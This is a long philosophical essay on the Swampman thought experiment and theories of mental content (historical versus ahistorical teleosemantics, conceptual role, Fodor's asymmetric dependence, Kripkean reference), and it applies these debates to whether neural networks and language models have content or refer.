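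Papineau's new reply distinguishes a role from whatever fills it. In everyday thought, a belief is a state that plays a certain role in producing behaviour. Teleosemantics adds that, in the actual world, states with a history of selection fill that role. Chemists likewise discovered that H2O is the stuff that fills lakes and quenches thirst. If you were dying of thirst in an alien desert, you would gladly drink from a pool of XYZ, and that would be no evidence against chemistry. Papineau says the implant and the swamp people are likewise no evidence against teleosemantics, because we care about the role, and something else fills it in those imaginary worlds.

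On this account the theory is not a claim about what is possible in every imaginable world, so Papineau is rejecting the third premise of the argument. He says that whether Swampman would really have beliefs depends on whether we use "belief" for the role or for whatever actually fills it, and he treats this as a question about English. His reply protects teleosemantics from Swampman, but it leaves historical externalism undecided because he doesn't say whether two present duplicates can differ in content.

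The reply also covers only imaginary cases. Papineau accepts that if there were plenty of actual swamp people, selected states would not be what fills the role of belief, and teleosemantics would be false. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, therefore tries to recreate the objection using only real organisms. Some critics appeal to traits so new that selection has not yet acted on them. *What really lives in the swamp?* points out that a defender can nearly always answer that such a trait comes from an older mechanism that selection did favour, so real examples are less clear-cut than Swampman.

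The philosopher Peter Schulte objects to the comparison with water, as Papineau (2022) explains in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*. Water also covers 71 per cent of the earth, but that isn't what makes something water. We say that water is H2O because its molecular structure explains the features by which we recognise it. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain the features by which we recognise beliefs in the way that molecular structure explains those of water. The features of beliefs are present causal powers, and the wiring of the brain explains them in Swampman as much as in us.

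Papineau concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works now. But he argues that Schulte takes too narrow a view of what can unify a kind, and that histories of selection make representation a single natural kind. His view is close to Millikan's, and it implies that Swampman is a fake representer, just as XYZ is fake water. The comparison with water shows that imagining a counterexample isn't enough to refute the theory, but the theory still needs a separate argument that history matters. Sebastián (2017), in *Functions and mental representation*, finds all the main replies to Swampman unsatisfactory and prefers a notion of function that doesn't depend on the past.

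### Refusing the story

Some philosophers think we shouldn't have opinions about Swampman. The best known is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Cow-sharks, Magnets, and Swampman* (1996) treats the case as too far-fetched to teach us anything. *What really lives in the swamp?* replies that scientists also use ridiculous set-ups. Researchers learned which features of prey matter to toads by showing them pieces of cardboard, which resemble worms and flies less than Swampman resembles Davidson. The artificial features of a case matter only if they undermine the inference someone draws from it.

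Millikan ends her paper with a half-serious doubt about whether Swampman is possible. Biologists say that large organic molecules can't form just from their parts colliding, because the parts won't stick together without a long series of helpful reactions. Physics might allow a dead body's decay to run in reverse, but the bodily processes of a man formed that way would also run in reverse, so the food inside him would become fresher.

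*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* raises a more serious objection to Davidson's claim that nobody could tell his replica from him. The replica appears in a different part of the swamp, with a brain that registers Davidson's position, posture and view, so nearly everything it perceives would conflict with what its brain has stored. Experience also takes place in a present that lasts for a short while, and a being that begins in an instant has no such present yet. The paper concludes that Swampman might well begin life completely confused, perhaps even insane, and would not go home and write philosophy articles.

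The point about location is fair, but we can easily fix the story by having the duplicate appear in a matching part of a matching swamp. The point about time is harder to assess. It relies on the claim that a snapshot leaves out motion, but a physicist's description of a system at an instant normally includes how fast its parts are moving. Even if the duplicate began confused, it might recover, and we could then ask whether its thoughts had content.

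Neither complaint applies to neural networks. Between uses, a network's weights are a stored list of numbers, so there is no posture that a copy could get wrong and no experience that copying could interrupt. A match by chance is extremely unlikely, since even a network with only a thousand weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000 possible settings. But we know exactly what a match would be, and no law of nature rules it out.

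### Content soon after creation

Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, accepts that Swampman has no content when it first appears, but argues that it would soon acquire some. His theory is about the kind of states that psychologists and neuroscientists study, such as those that guide an arm towards an object. It relies on what he calls task functions, which are outcomes of a system that meet two conditions.

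The first is robustness, which means that the system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances. The second is that someone designed the system to produce the outcome, or that the outcome has been stabilised in at least one of three ways:

- **Evolution:** producing the outcome contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it.
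- **Learning:** producing the outcome contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it.
- **Persistence:** the system is an organism, and producing the outcome contributed directly to its survival.

Shea illustrates this with a machine that an earthquake assembles by chance in an engineer's workshop. It rolls along a bench and stops at a point T, wherever it starts and however often someone pushes it away. Then a random event changes a setting, and the machine goes to a different point instead. Nothing about the machine determines whether it is now failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one. But suppose there is a power source at T, and the machine has already recharged there a few times. Reaching T is now part of why the machine is still running, so it fails when it stops somewhere else. We can explain that failure by saying that one of its internal states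 misrepresents where it is.

He makes the same point with two accidental monkeys. One reaches for grapes and gets them, while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, he argues, neither is getting anything right or wrong. After a while, getting grapes has fed the first monkey and strengthened its habit of reaching that way, while the second has had no similar benefit from missing them. Ordinary animals acquire some functions this way too, as Dretske's rat did when it learned to press the bar.

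This view is easier to accept than the view that only evolution counts, which implies that Swampman could live and learn for fifty years without having a single thought. *What really lives in the swamp?* replies that the objection still applies if Swampman is sent to the laboratory before it has learned anything. Shea accepts that the newborn Swampman has no content on his theory, arguing that there is not yet any success or failure for content to explain.

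Lalor thinks the wait is even shorter. Suppose his double appears with a fly buzzing around it and begins to wave its hand. At the first instant, its states aren't about the fly. Its eyes then follow the fly, its hand movements adjust, and feedback from these movements begins to sustain the states that control them. Lalor holds that the states are about the fly from then on. Similarly, states that respond to the edges of a tree come to represent edges within a few eye movements, because their match with real edges is one reason the brain keeps devoting resources to them. He compares the double to someone who rides a bicycle perfectly at the first attempt, since we don't take her lack of practice to show that she isn't riding.

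Lalor still requires contact with particular things. If someone moved the double from planet to planet so fast that it never completed an act of perception, its states would be about nothing, even if each planet had insects that looked like flies. His claim about feedback is the weak point, because for the first second or so the double's brain would probably have kept the same structures whether or not the fly was there, so success wouldn't yet explain why they remain. How soon the double's states gain content would then depend on how quickly using those structures affects whether the brain maintains them.

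The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* reaches a similar position by a different argument. It distinguishes things that some process has optimised from things that only look optimised. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas may briefly form the shape "1+1=2". If looking optimised were enough for meaning, this accident would mean something, but requiring an actual process of optimisation rules it out. Swampman differs from the gas because its brain would correct its thoughts as it looked around, and so would soon supply the missing process. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, replies that we can exclude the gas without mentioning history, because the gas has no mechanisms that produce and use the pattern, whereas Swampman has such mechanisms from the start. I think he is right that the gas example alone gives us no reason to prefer a historical theory.

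### A network with frozen weights

*The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that Shea's theory could allow language models to acquire content through interaction with their environment, learning and the stabilisation of successful patterns of use. A living Swampman could hardly avoid learning as it interacted with its environment, but a network with frozen weights can interact for years without learning, so we can use it to see which of the two matters.

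Suppose a swamp model turns up on someone's computer and translates French into English well. The owner uses it every day and never alters it. Good translation is a robust outcome, since the model produces it for many sentences in many settings. But today's good translations don't help explain why the model will translate well tomorrow, because its weights would have stayed the same if it had translated badly. So on Shea's definition, the model acquires no stabilised function, however long it runs. Lalor's view implies the same, since it requires feedback to be a reason why the relevant structures remain.

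If the owner unfreezes the weights and trains the model further, Shea's condition on learning could apply, provided gradient descent is the right kind of learning. The model would gain functions piecemeal, so training on translation might give it the function of translating but not that of playing chess, even if it played chess well. The better the model already was at a task, the less training could contribute to its functions. If it already gave almost every correct token a probability close to one, the gradient would be close to zero and the weights would barely change. Shea counts only what past outcomes actually contributed, so it would not be enough that training would have corrected the model if it had gone wrong.

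Retention by users is harder to judge. A company might test many models, copy the ones that translate well and delete the rest. The later copies would then exist because earlier ones translated well. This resembles natural selection, and Shea intends his evolutionary condition to cover traits that people pass on culturally. The copies could therefore plausibly acquire the function of translating.

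If the company merely keeps one file because it is useful, the only condition left is persistence, which Shea restricts to organisms to exclude cases such as a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it. His own example goes beyond this definition, because the machine on the bench isn't an organism but still gets a function from recharging. But that machine keeps itself running by what it does, whereas a stored file relies on its owner to keep it.

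The owner could also give the model a function just by deciding to use it as a translator. Shea says people could turn a glow-worm into a switch that puts the heating on when it gets dark, and he counts this as a function by design. But such a function, like the tachometer's, comes from people, so it can't show that the model's states have content in their own right.

The last possibility is learning within a prompt, the text that a language model receives as input. A model with frozen weights can still respond differently as this text grows. Shea describes an experiment in which people earn points by pressing one key for one image and another key for a second image. We could give a model the same task in words and add the score to the prompt after each choice. If the model comes to choose the first key for the first image because that choice earned points earlier, then past outcomes help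 to explain its present behaviour, and Shea's condition on learning seems to hold. The function would belong to the model together with that text, and would disappear when the conversation ended, unless the model saved a record and read it later.

If the prompt only contains examples to copy, there is no such feedback. Shea says that when people pick up a habit just by watching others, the habit's function has to come from elsewhere, such as the evolution of the habit in their community or of their ability to learn. A swamp model's ability to learn from examples has no history that could give the habit a function. Lalor says that Millikan and Neander take a stricter view, on which a creature without an evolutionary history can only "replica-learn". On that view, even the model that learned from its score would have acquired no content.

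## The case that present organisation fixes content

The swamp model on the owner's computer translates French exactly as a trained network with the same weights would, and no test of the two files could distinguish them. An ahistorical theorist explains this by saying that the swamp model also has whatever gives the trained network's states their content, so its states have content from the start.

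Present surroundings can still count on such a theory. If Davidson's lightning had struck on Twin Earth, Swampman might have had thoughts about XYZ.

Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, quotes Jerry Fodor, who pressed the disjunction problem, as holding that Swampman thinks that it's Wednesday and that water is wet, just as Davidson does. Swampman lacks Davidson's past but shares his dispositions, and in Fodor's words, "it's the counterfactuals that count for content".

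### Does the past do any work?

Intuitions about Swampman differ, so an ahistorical theorist needs a better argument than Fodor's confidence. One starts from the way behaviour comes about, and it is easiest to state for a neural network:

1. A network's weights and its input settle what it computes next. (If the program picks tokens at random, we have to add the random numbers it draws.)
2. Two networks with the same weights and the same input therefore produce the same output, whatever their pasts.
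3. So once we know the weights and the input, the past adds nothing to a causal explanation of the output.
4. Content helps to explain what a thinker does. You go to the fridge because you believe there is food in it.
5. Therefore, content doesn't depend on the past.

Several critics, listed in Hundertmark's *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023), object that historical theories leave content with no causal or explanatory power. A vending machine accepts a perfect forgery as readily as a genuine coin because its mechanism responds to weight and shape, not origin. If content depends on history, it seems as causally irrelevant as the coin's origin.

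Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* distinguishes a representation's content from its vehicle, the physical state that produces behaviour. To test whether a vehicle in a network affects behaviour, researchers edit the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and check whether the output changes as expected (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). The same edit would have the same effect on a swamp model.

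But if the argument shows that content can't depend on the past, it also shows that content can't depend on present surroundings, which is more than most ahistorical theorists want. Once we fix the signals reaching a brain, the chemistry of the lakes makes no difference to what the brain does next either. So only an internalist can accept the whole argument.

Dretske's reply does not dispute the first two steps. A visitor who presses a doorbell triggers the ring, but the electrician's work explains why that button rings a bell instead of opening the garage. Dretske would call the electrician's work a structuring cause, because it explains why the system is set up so that one event produces the other. In his example of a trained rat, the internal state C triggers the bar press, but only because training recruited C, which indicated the light, for that job. The rat's history therefore explains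 how its wiring came about, which a complete description of the present rat would not.

This reply blocks the argument, because content might explain why a state is connected to a movement without explaining each movement as it happens. But that possibility doesn't establish that content is historical. The rat was rewired because of what earlier instances of C indicated, and it isn't clear that the content of today's C explains anything further. Lightning is the only structuring cause of Swampman's wiring, yet Davidson's friends could still predict its movements by supposing that it thinks there is food in the fridge. Dretske has to call this explanation useful but false, and neither the doorbell example nor the rat example would persuade someone who thinks it's true.

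Another reply is that content explains why behaviour succeeds, not why it occurs. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". The weights and the prompt explain why it produced that word, but not why the answer was right, because that also depends on which city is the capital. Shea's account of the two accidental monkeys relied on a similar idea, that attributing content to them is justified because it explains why one gets the grapes and the other fails.

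This is the better reply, since one can accept the first three steps and still hold that history helps fix content. But it doesn't by itself show that content depends on history. Swampman gets through Davidson's front door because a state of its brain matches the position of the door, and that match is a present fact. It is harder to explain why getting through counts as a success and walking into the frame as a failure. Historical theorists appeal to past selection or learning, while ahistorical theorists have to find a standard in the present, and their theories differ mainly in where they look for it.

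### Roles, maps and laws

A mental state may get its content from its role in the rest of the thinker's mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, theories of this kind explain the meaning of an item by what a person does with it in language or thought. For example, the sight of something furry puts you into your *cat* state, which leads you to infer that an animal is present and to expect a miaow. If you also want to stroke a cat, you reach out your hand. On these theories, the state is about cats because it plays this role. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, counts the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances as part of its role, but not effects unrelated to meaning, such as a happy thought boosting someone's immunity.

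Swampman's states play the same roles as Davidson's, so on this theory they have content immediately. Errors appear as conflicts with the thinker's other states. When a fox puts Joan into her *cat* state, she expects a miaow but hears a bark, and she would reject the thought after a closer look. Some versions add a second factor, a relation between the state and things in the world, to settle what the thought is true of. These versions are ahistorical only if that relation is a present one.

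Structural theories hold that internal states represent things when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Suppose three states in an animal's brain lie at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from each other on some physical measure, and three feeding places are 30, 40 and 50 metres apart. The states could guide the animal from place to place, as a map would, because the two sets of distances are in the same proportions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models' internal states have this kind of structure, citing studies of how the models handle colours and directions.

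Swampman has Davidson's mental map of the neighbourhood because its brain has the same structure as his. The philosopher Robert Cummins explains error as a mismatch between a representation's content and its target. A bad map of Lisbon is a perfect map of some possible city, and its mistakes are the differences between that city and Lisbon, its target.

Fodor's own theory relies on laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out its conditions, which for the content *cat* come to this:

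1. It is a law that cats cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because cats do, and the reverse isn't true.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It doesn't matter which connection came first.

If cats no longer put Joan into the state, foxes wouldn't either, because a fox has this effect only when she mistakes it for a cat. But if she learned to recognise foxes, cats would still put her into the state. The fox connection depends on the cat connection but not the other way round, so philosophers call this the asymmetric dependence theory. On this theory, the state is about cats, and Joan is wrong when a fox causes it. Salivating doesn't mean *food*, even though Pavlov's dog salivated at a bell only because it had first salivated at food. The third condition excludes such cases.

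Swampman meets these conditions if Davidson does, because they concern what would cause its states, not what has caused them. The theory also allows for thoughts about things nobody has encountered. Fodor holds that people can think about unicorns because unicorns would cause the right state if there were any, whereas a theory that requires past contact needs some other explanation. Artiga (2012) describes a related proposal by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who also hoped to solve the Swampman problem. On this proposal, a person's concept is about dogs partly because dogs cause it in all nearby possible worlds where the person has it.

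### Functions without a past

An ahistorical theorist can also keep the teleosemantic idea that content comes from functions but explain functions differently. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. If functions come from past selection or from a designer's plans, no heart in that world has a function. Bigelow and Pargetter reject this result and propose that a trait has a function if it gives a creature a propensity to survive in its natural habitat. A propensity can exist without showing itself, since most bees never use their stings and a fragile glass may never break.

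Propensity theorists also think that historical theories prevent functions from explaining why traits persist. We would like to say that a trait persisted because it served a function, but this explanation is circular if serving a function consists in having persisted because of some effect. On the propensity theory, the trait had the function from its first appearance, so the function helps to explain why it lasted. Mitchell, in *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, replies that this approach fails to address the explanatory problem that historical theories were developed to solve. A propensity can explain why hearts are likely to last, but we may also want to know why there are any hearts, which their past effects explain.

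*Teleosemantics without Etiology* (Nanay 2014) applies a similar notion of function to content. For Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness in situations fairly close to the actual one. Wiggling your ears doesn't have the function of killing approaching predators, even though that would be useful, because the possibility is too remote. A heart that skips a beat malfunctions because pumping would have contributed to fitness. In the same way, a mental state represents something if carrying information about it would contribute to the organism's fitness.

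Nanay also argues that historical theories of function are circular in another way. They explain what your heart is for by what earlier hearts did, so they first need an account of what makes something a heart. The most plausible account is that hearts are things with the function of pumping blood. The charge isn't decisive, because a historical theorist might try to group hearts by descent instead, as biologists group cows.

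Nanay limits his theory of content to what he calls pragmatic representations, which directly guide actions. To pick up a cup, for example, you have to represent its position, size and weight. Swampman has such states the first time it reaches for a cup. If one of them represents the cup as too far to the left, that state is wrong, because tracking the cup's real position would have helped Swampman pick it up. Nanay considers a case in which accuracy is fatal, where someone throws a hand grenade at you and you catch it. He replies that the same information would have allowed you to duck, and that content on his theory depends on nearby possibilities, not on what actually happened.

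Timothy Schroeder, whose theory Hundertmark also discusses, holds that functions depend on present feedback. The body, for example, regulates its temperature by detecting and correcting departures from a target. If Swampman's visual system would similarly correct a state that didn't match the door's position, that state has the function of matching the door's position.

These theories are about organisms, but Bigelow and Pargetter are attracted to a broader version that covers tools, in which a feature has a function if its effects make it likely that nature or people will select it. The swamp translator would have a function on its first day, because its owner is already disposed to keep it for its translations, whereas Shea's theory gave it no stabilised function. However, the translator's function comes from people, as the tachometer's did.

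### Interpreting present behaviour

On Dennett's view, roughly, a system has the beliefs and desires that we need to attribute to it to predict its behaviour as that of a rational agent. Swampman easily meets this condition. Suppose it goes to the hall for an umbrella that someone removed an hour ago. We make best sense of this by saying that it wants the umbrella and falsely believes the umbrella is in the hall, so the overall pattern of its behaviour determines what counts as an error.

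Davidson also tied content to interpretation, but his interpreter has to know about a speaker's past dealings with things. Dennett's interpreter needs only enough behaviour to find a pattern, though some systems may not have one. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a language model's outputs are stable enough that the best way to explain them is as promoting goals. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

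### Information that a system has never used

Historical theories face a further objection that doesn't involve accidental duplicates. Cummins, Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues (2006), in *Representation and unexploited content*, point out that a representation may have content that the system containing it can't yet use. They argue that cognitive science needs this unexploited content and that teleosemantics can't allow for it.

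Suppose a delivery rider has memorised a street map and has only used it to choose which turnings to take. The map also determines the straight-line distance between any two shops, which she has never needed. Then her firm starts sending parcels by drone, and she quickly becomes good at estimating flight times. The natural explanation is that her mental map already represented those distances and she has now learned to read them off. But if content comes only from past use, the map didn't represent the distances until she had used them successfully, so the fact that it represents them can't explain her first successes.

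A teleosemanticist can answer that the map carried information about the distances without representing them. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can carry information that is useless for the current task, in an unusable format or not used by the system. A rat looking for food in a maze doesn't need to know the texture of the walls, but the texture could help it find a place to climb out. If the rat learned to climb quickly, information already in its brain could explain why, even if the brain didn't represent texture beforehand. The distinction is also useful for networks. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read some fact off a network's activations, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that the probe may succeed by using information that the network itself doesn't use.

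This answer is incomplete because the unused parts of a map can be wrong. If the rider's mental map puts two shops too close together, it seems to have been wrong about them before anyone thought of drones. The teleosemanticist can explain this by appealing to the function of the mechanism that makes the maps. If evolution favoured brains that build maps matching the whole layout of a place, each new map has the function of matching all of it, including distances its owner has never needed. The octopus's new skin pattern got its function in a similar way.

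Unexploited content is therefore a serious problem for a theory on which each state gets its content from its own history of use, as in Dretske's rat example. It is less serious for Millikan and Ryder, who let new states inherit functions from older mechanisms, although they can count as content only the kind of information that the older mechanism has the function of supplying. A trained network has no evolved mechanism for making maps, so a defender of this approach would have to find a similarly general function in the network's training or design.

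### The price of leaving history out

A functional role theorist has to say which dispositions make up a state's role. Joan is disposed to enter her *cat* state when she sees a cat, but also when she sees a small fox at dusk. If both dispositions count, the disjunction problem returns. If only the first counts, the theorist needs a reason to treat the second as an error. The fact that Joan would change her mind on a closer look is some reason, but people sometimes reason their way out of true beliefs too.

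Structural theories allow a representation to have too many contents. Distances of 3, 4 and 5 mirror the animal's feeding places, but they also mirror any other three places spaced in the same proportions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. The picture resembles both women equally, but it is a picture of Judy because of her part in producing it. Cummins could say that Judy is its target, but he would then have to explain what fixes a target, and the photograph example suggests that history may do so.

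A richer structure will match fewer things by chance, but a large network also offers more opportunities for chance matches. Some researchers found that different AI models arrange their internal states more similarly as they get larger, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes a later analysis by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that accidental correlations also increase with scale. When they corrected for this, much of the apparent agreement disappeared. The paper adds that even genuine agreement between two models wouldn't show what either model's states are about.

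Fodor's theory has trouble with things that a thinker can't tell apart. Aydede imagines two communities without modern chemistry, living in separate parts of a wood and unable to travel between them. One has only H2O and the other only XYZ. Smith, from the first community, would call either liquid "water". For his word to mean only H2O, his disposition to apply it to XYZ must depend on his disposition to apply it to H2O, and not the reverse. But we could break one connection and keep the other only by enabling Smith to distinguish the liquids, which would change the dispositions in question. As he is, neither connection can be broken without the other, so his word means *H2O or XYZ*. Aydede thinks we should perhaps welcome this result. It means, though, that if someone carried Smith to the other side of the wood overnight, he would make no mistake in calling the liquid there "water".

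Two other objections apply more widely. A well-placed electrode could cause Joan's *cat* state whether or not cats do, just as an engineer can set a network's activations by hand. The state would then fail the second condition, and so would most others, since an electrode could probably cause almost any brain state. It's also hard to explain why the fox connection should depend on the cat connection without saying that the state means *cat*, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

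Indeterminate content alone doesn't favour historical theories, because their proponents disagree about what the frog's signal means. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, treats indeterminacy as one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content in general. The lack of a stable standard of error is a problem more distinctive to non-historical theories. Hundertmark turns it into a dilemma for theories like Nanay's and Schroeder's, which make content depend on what a system would do and so must specify the conditions.

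If content depends on the thinker's actual body and surroundings, it is too easily lost. On Schroeder's theory, a visual system's states would have no content in a pitch-dark room, because the system would no longer correct them, yet people can hallucinate in the dark. An animal in a sheltered breeding programme may have offspring whatever it does. On Nanay's theory, it would then have no pragmatic representations, because none of its states would contribute to its fitness, although it plainly still acts.

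The alternative is to ask what the system would do in standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because the standard conditions for dissolving don't include cling film. But the standard conditions for a brain include working eyes, healthy muscles and a suitable environment. Hundertmark argues that these are the conditions in which everything works as designed, and that design is a historical notion, which in biology means selection.

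A theorist could try to define standard conditions without history, but the available definitions have problems. Bigelow and Pargetter rely on a creature's natural habitat, and they say that if the environment suddenly changed, we would at first still use "natural habitat" for the old one. Their definition therefore depends on the past. It also leaves Swampman's natural habitat unclear, since Swampman has never lived anywhere. For Nanay, which possibilities are close enough depends on the explanatory context. Hundertmark objects that this makes functions depend partly on our explanatory interests, which themselves have content.

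Interpreters also struggle if they can look only at a network's present state. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her the network's ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 weighted connections, but this doesn't answer her question. The bank explains why the network evaluates creditworthiness at all by describing how it was trained. Engineers gave it millions of old cases and adjusted its weights to bring its scores closer to those of human assessors. With different training data, the same program could have evaluated people's political affiliations instead.

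An ahistorical interpreter could point out that the bank now uses the score to decide who gets a loan. But that use gives the score only the kind of content a printed page has, and the score may track income or postcode as closely as it tracks creditworthiness. The training data offer a way to choose between these readings, because the network learned to match the scores of human assessors who were trying to judge creditworthiness.

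## The case that language models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text

Language models, like SmartCredit, learn from data that people produced. The people who wrote their training text were writing about Paris, water and the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and perhaps a model's words are about those things because the writers' words were. This theory is also historical, but unlike Millikan's and Dretske's, it relies on a link to earlier speakers and doesn't require anything to spread or earn a reward because of what it is about.

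### How a name keeps its bearer

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that you can use a name to refer to someone even if the only thing you believe about them is false. For example, some people believe only one thing about Einstein, that he invented the atomic bomb, yet they are still talking about Einstein. This is a problem for an older view, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that your use of a name refers to whoever fits the description you associate with it. If that view were right, these people's "Einstein" would refer to whoever did invent the bomb.

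Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides Kripke's alternative into two parts. First, someone fixes the name's reference, either by pointing ("let's call this baby Richard") or by giving a description. Then other people pick up the name and pass it on. A speaker later in the chain may have heard of Richard Feynman in the marketplace but forgotten who mentioned him, and she may be unable to tell him from another physicist. She still refers to Feynman because the chain of speakers from whom she got the name leads back to him.

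Kripke adds the condition that people learning a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition and has started a new chain.

Kripke thought words such as "gold" work in much the same way. Speakers fix the reference of "gold" with samples, and the word then applies to anything made of the same substance, even if nobody yet knows what it is. This fits Putnam's Twin Earth example, in which the two men's uses of "water" go back to different liquids.

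A chain also determines what counts as an error. If someone says that Feynman was a chemist, the sentence is false because the man at the start of the chain was not a chemist. The name refers to him whether or not anyone ever benefited from using it, whereas the frog's signal got its content from helping frogs catch food.

### From Luke to a language model

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this idea to language models. They imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile, your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Kurt Gödel proved this result, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything.

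Luke's advantage over the ants is that he got the name "Peano" from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Knowledge of Peano can't explain the advantage, because Luke has read only one sentence about him, and it was wrong.

Suppose a language model learns from the sentence Luke read and later produces it. One objection to saying that its "Peano" refers is that the model has only received strings of symbols, and a string's form doesn't determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in the training data have histories, which can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them. Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either. On this view, what a model's words refer to depends on its data origin as well as its update history.

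Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that the model's words refer, because that depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano, which they leave open. Chatbots converse much as members do, but they may lack the intention to use words as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that any intention required for membership must be very slight, since small children use names successfully without thinking about reference or communities.

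They also describe Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen connecting him to the world. If he gradually learned to send sensible messages, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. This is good evidence that a speaker can refer to things without having seen or touched anything in the outside world. But Izzy is a human who presumably has intentions, so his case doesn't show whether a system without intentions could refer.

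### What training has to preserve

Koch tries to explain how language models could inherit reference without appealing to intentions. He assumes that the models have no mental states, and distinguishes between learning a name and using it later. He argues that people usually say "Obama" without intending to follow earlier speakers, so for later uses it is enough that they don't intend to depart from earlier usage. A model with no intentions meets that condition.

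Learning a name takes more, because something has to ensure that the learner's use continues the earlier one. In people, an intention does this. In language models, Koch argues, their design does it, since developers build them to apply words as the training text does. Kripke introduced his condition to exclude cases like the aardvark, and a model without intentions can't decide to give a name to something else. (If a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon, the chatbot may use the name for the aardvark, but it is then continuing a chain that the user started.)

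Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, disputes Koch's claim that models apply words in "just the same way" as their training texts. Green objects that models represent words as lists of numbers that depend on how the words are distributed in text, which doesn't seem to be how people learn language. Green also objects that a person can look at a beach ball and call it red, but a model that processes only text can't. Koch gives two replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, and both seem right. He replies to the first objection that he was describing what developers build models to do, and that a model can continue people's use of a name by a very different mechanism. He replies to the second that Kripke's account is meant to cover speakers who couldn't recognise what they are talking about.

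Koch's appeal to design is still ambiguous. Suppose lightning strikes a computer and accidentally creates a working training program, which someone then runs on ordinary human text. The resulting model would continue people's use of "Peano" as reliably as any other model, although nobody designed the program. Koch says in his reply that reference needs only something that ensures continuity between past and future uses. If so, the accidental program is sufficient, and reference depends on how training works and where the text came from.

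In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler thinks the designers' intentions are essential. He denies that training connects a model to Kripke's chains, because the training program uses text only as data about which words tend to follow which. Similarly, what Kant meant would make no difference to a count of how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. In Wheeler's view, a model's sentences can be true or false because its developers meant to build something that gives true answers, and succeeded. He compares the model to a thermostat, whose display, like the tachometer's needle, can be right or wrong because of what its makers designed it to do.

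Wheeler's comparison with counting doesn't show that the chain is broken. A typesetter who can't read Italian may treat an Italian text as a series of shapes, but the book he sets still refers to the people its author wrote about. Wheeler's own account also depends on the training text. Developers didn't have most of its names in mind, so a general intention to produce true answers can't by itself make "Peano" refer to Peano and not to Gödel. Wheeler agrees with Koch that a model's sentences have meaning only because people wrote its training text intentionally.

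### Words that keep their meaning

Kripke's account works best for names and for kinds of thing that people can pick out by example. Koch extends it to social kinds such as money, but nobody could have introduced "not" or "every" by pointing at a sample.

Green offers a more general account, based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act. To perform one, according to Green, you have to produce words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, but you needn't know what they mean. If you recite the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, your words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settled in the same pattern would mean nothing. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that all their words have their usual meanings.

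Koch objects that a phatic act requires an intention to speak the language, since a cough that happens to sound like "go" isn't an English word. He also makes up a name, "Buguhajorishka". If someone happens to have that name, Koch hasn't referred to them, even though his grammar is correct. This example shows that sensitivity to grammar can't connect a name to its bearer. Green has to assume that the words already belong to a language, which leaves unexplained how a model's output comes to belong to it.

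Jumbly Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that it is a mistake to judge a model's words by theories of mental content. Words depend on a language that already exists, so they can have meaning even if the system producing them has no thoughts. He supports this with two theories of linguistic meaning.

In his account of naming practices, the British philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished between producers, who have dealings with the bearer of a name, and consumers, who pick the name up from others and rely on them for its reference. Nearly everyone who now uses the name "Peano" is a consumer. A language model could be one too, since a consumer doesn't need to have met the bearer.

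The second is Millikan's account of linguistic conventions, which is separate from her theory of mental content. On this account, speakers copy words from one another, and a word stays in use because it has effects that benefit both speakers and hearers. "Rain" stays in use because people often succeed in using it to tell each other about rain. Each new use inherits this function from the uses it was copied from, whatever the speaker is thinking. A model's use of "rain" also derives from human uses, so it has the same function. This kind of selection acts on words in a community, so the model's own states don't need any history of success.

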